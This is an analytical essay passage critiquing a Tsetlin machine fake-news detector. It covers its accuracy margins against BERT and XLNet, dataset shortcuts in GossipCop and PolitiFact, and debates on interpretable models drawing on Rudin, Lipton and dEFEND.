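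On PolitiFact the classes are closer in size, so the choice of F1 score matters less. The implied F1 is 0.81 for fake articles, and the macro F1 is 0.86. If BERT's 0.87 and XLNet's 0.90 are also macro scores, both models beat the Tsetlin machine. Oddly, the results also imply that the detector would recognise over 99% of the real articles but only 69% of the fake ones. An F1 of 0.901 is almost the highest possible with an accuracy of 0.871, so small differences between the five runs could change these percentages.

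### How much of the difference is noise?

A quarter of PolitiFact is only about 239 articles. For an accuracy of 0.871 on a test set of that size, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.871 \times 0.129}{239}} \approx 0.042,$$

or about 4 points either way. Averaging five splits narrows this somewhat, but the splits draw on the same 954 articles, and even testing on all of them would leave a margin of 2 points. The Tsetlin machine is 0.9 points behind BERT and 2.4 behind XLNet, so PolitiFact can't settle the order of the three. GossipCop has about 5,058 test articles and a margin of about 1 point, and there the gaps are 0.8 and 1.3 points.

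A better check is to compare two models article by article. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) did this on another fake news collection with McNemar's test, which counts only the articles that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. The top two models had 19 such articles out of 7,766 in the test set, and the split of 8 to 11 was too close to show that either model was better. Bhattarai and colleagues report no such test.

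The 2022 version adds ± values, which the preprint lacked, but doesn't define them, and they are hard to interpret. PolitiFact accuracy appears as "0.871±0.24". Taken literally, that is a spread of 24 percentage points, which would put the upper end above 100%. If it means 0.24 percentage points, it is too small to be the spread between random splits, which should be about 2 points with so few test articles. The ±0.001 for the PolitiFact F1 is too small for the same reason. The 0.24 could be a misprint for 0.024, which would match the expected spread in accuracy.

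The Tsetlin machine's result is still respectable. It came within one percentage point of BERT's accuracy on both datasets without pretrained embeddings (word representations learned beforehand from other text). On PolitiFact, its only training data came from about 715 articles. The comparison with BERT is also the soundest in the table, because Bhattarai and colleagues presumably ran BERT and XLNet themselves on the same data. The two papers by Shu and colleagues that they cite for the baselines include neither model.

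BERT's reported accuracy varies between papers. *KITE* (2026) lists text-only BERT at 0.843 on PolitiFact and 0.871 on GossipCop. Against those figures, the Tsetlin machine would score 3 points higher on PolitiFact and 3 points lower on GossipCop. A different sample or training setup can evidently change BERT's score by more than the gap between BERT and the Tsetlin machine.

### Where the scores stand now

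Researchers still use both datasets, but there is no common leaderboard. Twitter's rules require each team to collect its own copy of the data, as *Fake News Detection with Heterogeneous Transformer* (2022) explains, so the article counts vary from paper to paper. Some of the original links have also died, so *ZoFia* (2025) used a version that other researchers had re-released.

On PolitiFact, the best recent scores are somewhat higher than the Tsetlin machine's. The 2022 paper on CLIP-guided learning reached 0.942 with text and images, but it used only 104 test articles and reported the score from the training epoch that did best on them. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.906 by giving a RoBERTa-based detector background that GPT-4o had written about each article. The test set had 45 real and 45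 fake articles, so the margin of error is about 6 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the same articles in a happy tone, accuracy fell to 0.756.

GossipCop has proved more stubborn. Guo and colleagues got 0.767 there, and the three other detectors they tested got between 0.680 and 0.759. These scores look worse than the Tsetlin machine's 0.842, but the test set was half fake, so guessing gets 50% instead of 76%. The Tsetlin machine's implied recall is 0.90 for real articles and 0.67 for fake ones, which would average out to about 0.78 on a balanced test. The same calculation for PolitiFact gives about 0.84, clearly below 0.906. (Both figures rest on the assumptions behind the F1 calculation, and the Tsetlin machine had more than twice as many GossipCop articles to learn from as the detectors of Guo and colleagues.)

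*Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* describes a detector that uses images as well as text. On a GossipCop test set that was 81% real news, it reached an accuracy of 0.880, with an F1 of 0.93 for real news but only 0.64 for fake news. The Tsetlin machine's implied F1 for fake news is slightly higher, at 0.67, but its data contained a larger share of fake articles, which makes a high score easier to get. On these figures, neither images nor newer language models have clearly improved the detection of GossipCop's fake stories, at least among detectors that learn from its labels.

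General-purpose language models can judge an article without any training on these datasets. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested four on real GossipCop articles, 1,421 of them entertainment gossip and 379 hard news. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called the gossip fake substantially more often than the hard news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no such gap. The experiment measured only false alarms on real articles, so its results can't be compared with the Tsetlin machine's accuracy.

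## What do the learned words reveal, and do they support interpretable AI?

The Tsetlin machine came close to BERT's accuracy without beating it, so the main reason to use it is that people can read its rules. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for models of this kind in her much-cited paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use inherently interpretable models, whose working parts they can read, instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations such as LIME's.

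Rudin argues that a post-hoc model can't imitate the original perfectly, because then nobody would need the original. The imitation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its readers don't know where. Even a close match can mislead, as Rudin shows with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model and accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use features that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history, rather than race itself, and combine them in ways a linear model can't copy.

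Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful features. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped far more than changing the algorithm, because it showed the team what was wrong with the data.

Lipton (2016) had already asked what "interpretable" means in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He calls a model simulatable if a person can take in all of it and work through a prediction in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. He denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these categories and counts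 even complicated models as decomposable if they add up separate effects that people can inspect one by one.

Bhattarai and colleagues call their detector "intrinsically interpretable", both as a whole and for single verdicts. They cite neither Rudin nor Lipton. But Jiao and Granmo also co-wrote *Interpretability in Word Sense Disambiguation using Tsetlin Machine* (Yadav, Jiao and colleagues, 2021), which is about telling apart the senses of a word and cites Rudin on the black-box problem.

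Granmo has argued more strongly for interpretable AI elsewhere. In University of Agder's *Artificial intelligence from UiA at technology exhibition*, he says that deep learning shows only "statistics and superficial correlations". An interview in sciencenorway.no's *Can a Norwegian invention revolutionise artificial intelligence?* gives the example of a neural network that may fail to separate birds from the trees they sit in, and treat green as part of what a bird is. In a talk abstract, Granmo describes both the Tsetlin machine's learned model and its learning process as "easy to follow and explain".

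### Words that identify the outlet

The word lists are the best evidence for interpretable AI because they let readers see that the detector relies on words that happen to accompany fake or true news, much as an image classifier might identify a bird by the tree behind it.

The website GossipCop scored entertainment stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). It mainly debunked stories, so almost 90% of its scores were below 5. Because this left few real stories, Shu and colleagues took only fake ones from GossipCop. For real news, they used E! Online, an entertainment site, and counted everything it published as real. If the collection matches this description, a program could classify almost every article correctly by recognising E! Online's pages, without assessing whether a story is true.

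The fake stories also come from a limited set of outlets. Shu and colleagues counted 6,048 of them from 209 publishers, 114 of which published only one each. From these counts, the other 95 published 98% of the fake stories, an average of about 62 each. With a random split, most of these 95 will appear in both the training and the test articles.

The most frequent plain words in the clauses for true GossipCop news include "season", "show", "series" and "character", which suggest television coverage. The words on the fake side fall into three groups. (The grouping is an inference from the words, since Bhattarai and colleagues don't trace them to articles.)

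| Possible origin | Present, in clauses for fake news | Absent, in clauses for true news |
|---|---|---|
| Names of gossip outlets | insider 152, hollywood 80, radar 32 | insider 918, hollywood 802, radar 646 |
| Anonymous sourcing | source 357 | source 802, exclusively 551 |
| Fact-checkers' language | rumors 86, gossip 49, claim 33 | cop 588, publication 579, rumor 537 |

Shu and colleagues name hollywoodlife.com and celebrityinsider.org among the repeat publishers of fake stories, and Radar Online is another gossip site. "Insider" could come from an outlet's name or from phrases like "an insider tells us". The phrase would be a clue about sourcing and so a better reason for suspicion than an outlet's name, though real entertainment stories quote unnamed people too.

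The fact-checkers' language may point to a worse problem, which is that some debunkings were labelled "fake". GossipCop didn't link to the stories it debunked, so Shu and colleagues had to search for them. They took a headline such as "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report", removed the negative words and put the rest into Google. Such a search could easily return GossipCop's own article, and "cop" would then be a useful word for classifying it as fake. "Domain", which is in the PolitiFact lists, could have a similar origin, because many fake news sites had shut down and an expired site often shows a notice about its domain name. The word counts can't confirm either explanation, but a researcher could use them to choose which articles to check.

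Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021; not the Zhou behind SAFE) did investigate FakeNewsNet in this way, in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*. They trained logistic regression on the titles alone and got an accuracy of about 78%. A BERT-based model that was also given the full articles got 81%. The top five words for reliable news included "season" and "awards", and the top five for unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how fact-checking websites select stories, since the unreliable ones mostly have clickbait titles about celebrities. They also found articles that didn't match their labels, and suspect that the search step caused the mismatches.

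Always answering "real" would score about 75% if Zhou and colleagues used the same mix of articles as Shu and colleagues. The 78% accuracy from titles alone would then be only 3 points above that baseline, and a large language model given the full text would be 6 points above it. The top words are therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the accuracy is.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much outlets matter using NELA, a larger collection that labels whole websites instead of single articles. With a random split, a model given titles and articles was 97% accurate. When the test articles came from websites absent from the training data, its accuracy fell to 80% on average. GossipCop's real stories are also labeled by website, but if they all come from E! Online, nobody can repeat this test on GossipCop, because it has no second source of real stories to hold out.

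*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested four other possible shortcuts by arranging the data so that each one was misleading in the test set. For example, most fake training articles might have a negative tone and most real ones a positive tone, with the reverse in the test set. On GossipCop, the biggest effect came from perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's wording is to a language model. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, fell from 79.1% with random training articles to 25.6%, because it followed the cue even when the cue was wrong. Broad topic made little difference (88.2% against 85.3%). These test sets were probably tiny, since the perplexity figures fit 34 and 11 correct answers out of 43. Because the researchers built the shortcuts into the training data, the results also don't establish that the original dataset contains them.

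A simpler check is to test a detector on another dataset. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on FakeNewsNet and got an accuracy of 83.7% and a macro F1 of 0.768 on held-out articles from the same dataset. On two other fake news datasets, accuracy fell to about chance (49.8% and 50.2%) and macro F1 to 0.462 and 0.482. Part of the fall must come from the change of subject, since FakeNewsNet is mostly entertainment and the other two are mostly politics. The Tsetlin machine wasn't in this test, but it would probably do badly too, because words like "season" and "insider" are of little use for judging a story about tax policy.

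Bhattarai and colleagues don't draw these conclusions from their word lists. Their introduction says that transparent reasons help people find and fix a model's weaknesses, which is also what Rudin valued in New York. But they treat the lists as a description of fake news, and call the model "a global interpretation of fake news". For GossipCop, the lists at least partly reflect how Shu and colleagues collected the articles.

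### A linear model gives much the same warning

Linear models expose the shortcut too. "Season", "insider", "hollywood" and "radar" are also in the ELI5 lists, which appear to come from a linear model, and Zhou and colleagues found "season" with logistic regression. This supports Rudin's general argument for readable models, but it gives no reason to choose a Tsetlin machine with thousands of clauses over a linear model with one weight per word.

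Bhattarai and colleagues point to negation as their machine's advantage, but a linear model can use absence too. If $x$ is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, then a weight $w$ on the word's absence is

$$w(1 - x) = w - wx,$$

which is a constant plus a negative weight on its presence. A clause that contains only "not insider" therefore adds nothing that a linear model lacks.

The Tsetlin machine differs from a linear model mainly in that its clauses join words with AND, as in the XOR example. A clause such as "source AND NOT season" (an invented example) can make "source" count only in stories that aren't about television series. Without a linear model tested on the same data, it is unclear whether such combinations matter for these articles.

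Granmo and Jiao later worked on shortcuts directly. *Robust Interpretable Text Classification Against Spurious Correlations Using AND-Rules with Negation* (Yadav, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) proposed negation as part of the defence. Negation alone is unlikely to be enough on GossipCop. The five most frequent negated words in the clauses for true news are "insider", "source", "hollywood", "radar" and "cop", and a rule that relies on their absence uses the same shortcut as one that relies on their presence.

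### Ten thousand readable clauses

The detector is decomposable by Lipton's definitions, because a reader can understand any one clause and each satisfied clause contributes exactly one vote. But it isn't simulatable, because checking 10,000 clauses against an article would take a person about 28 hours at ten seconds each.

Long clauses make the model even harder to interpret. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Abeyrathna and colleagues limited clauses to well within that range on BBC sports articles and maintained accuracy with up to 80 times fewer literals. Such a limit makes individual rules short enough to read, but a model with 10,000 three-word rules still contains 30,000 words and negations. Someone could read a sample of the rules or search them for suspicious words, but couldn't hold the whole model in mind.

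Some later Tsetlin research on text has aimed for higher accuracy by adding other methods. In *An Interpretable Knowledge Representation Framework for Natural Language Processing with Cross-Domain Application* (2023), Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao use a Tsetlin machine to build a representation of the text that a simple classifier can sort. They clearly improved on the plain Tsetlin machine and approached the accuracy of neural networks. Yadav's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Architectures and Algorithms for Natural Language Processing*, feeds information from a Tsetlin machine into a neural network to make the network's attention weights easier to read. Gao and colleagues use a large language model before training the final classifier. The extra parts may well be worthwhile, but they give a reader more to understand than clauses and votes.

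The claim that neural networks are black boxes has become less secure. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that people can now understand most individual neurons in large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Even if each neuron is readable, the whole network may not be, and the same is true of a Tsetlin machine and its clauses.

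### Explanations tested on people

Bhattarai and colleagues report no test of whether people understand the clauses or word counts, or make better decisions with them. Shu and colleagues did show people the explanations from dEFEND, their 2019 detector. In their preprint, Bhattarai and colleagues claimed to be first on "explainability", which they changed to "interpretability" in the published version. The new word does little to support the claim, since Shu and colleagues had already described dEFEND as capturing the "intrinsic explainability" of news sentences.

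dEFEND is a neural network that reads an article together with the comments about it on social media. It turns each sentence and each comment into a list of numbers, and compares every comment with every sentence:

$$F = \tanh(C^{\top} W S).$$

The columns of $S$ represent the sentences, and those of $C$ represent the comments. The network learns $W$ during training and uses these comparisons to calculate a weight for each sentence and comment. It bases its verdict on the weighted sums, and the comments with the largest weights become the explanation.

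Shu and colleagues showed crowd workers two lists of five comments for each of 50 fake stories, one from dEFEND and one from a rival neural network that also weights comments. Three workers judged each story. Shu and colleagues report that dEFEND's list won 98 of the 150 judgements, and the majority vote on 32 of the 50 stories. However, the workers chose dEFEND by 3–0 on 14 stories and by 2–1 on 18, and rejected it by 2–1 on 11 and by 3–0 on seven, which adds up to 89 judgements in its favour, not 98. Even the 32 stories are modest evidence, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in fifteen.

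In a second task, workers rated how well single comments explained the story, and dEFEND did better there too. It averaged 0.71 for putting the best comments first, against 0.55 for the rival. Neither task tested whether the comments helped people recognise fake news.

The comments can still give a kind of reason that a word count doesn't. One fake story claimed that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. In the comment dEFEND ranked highest, a user objected that a president has no power to do this and that it would take an act of Congress. A reader can check that objection, and if it is right, the story is probably false. But the comment had only 1.6% of the total comment weight, so it may explain little of how dEFEND reached its verdict.

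The Tsetlin machine's satisfied clauses are exactly what produced its verdict, but the word "insider" is no reason to think that a story is false. A fact-checker needs an account of how the world works as well as how the model works, and Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field means only the second.
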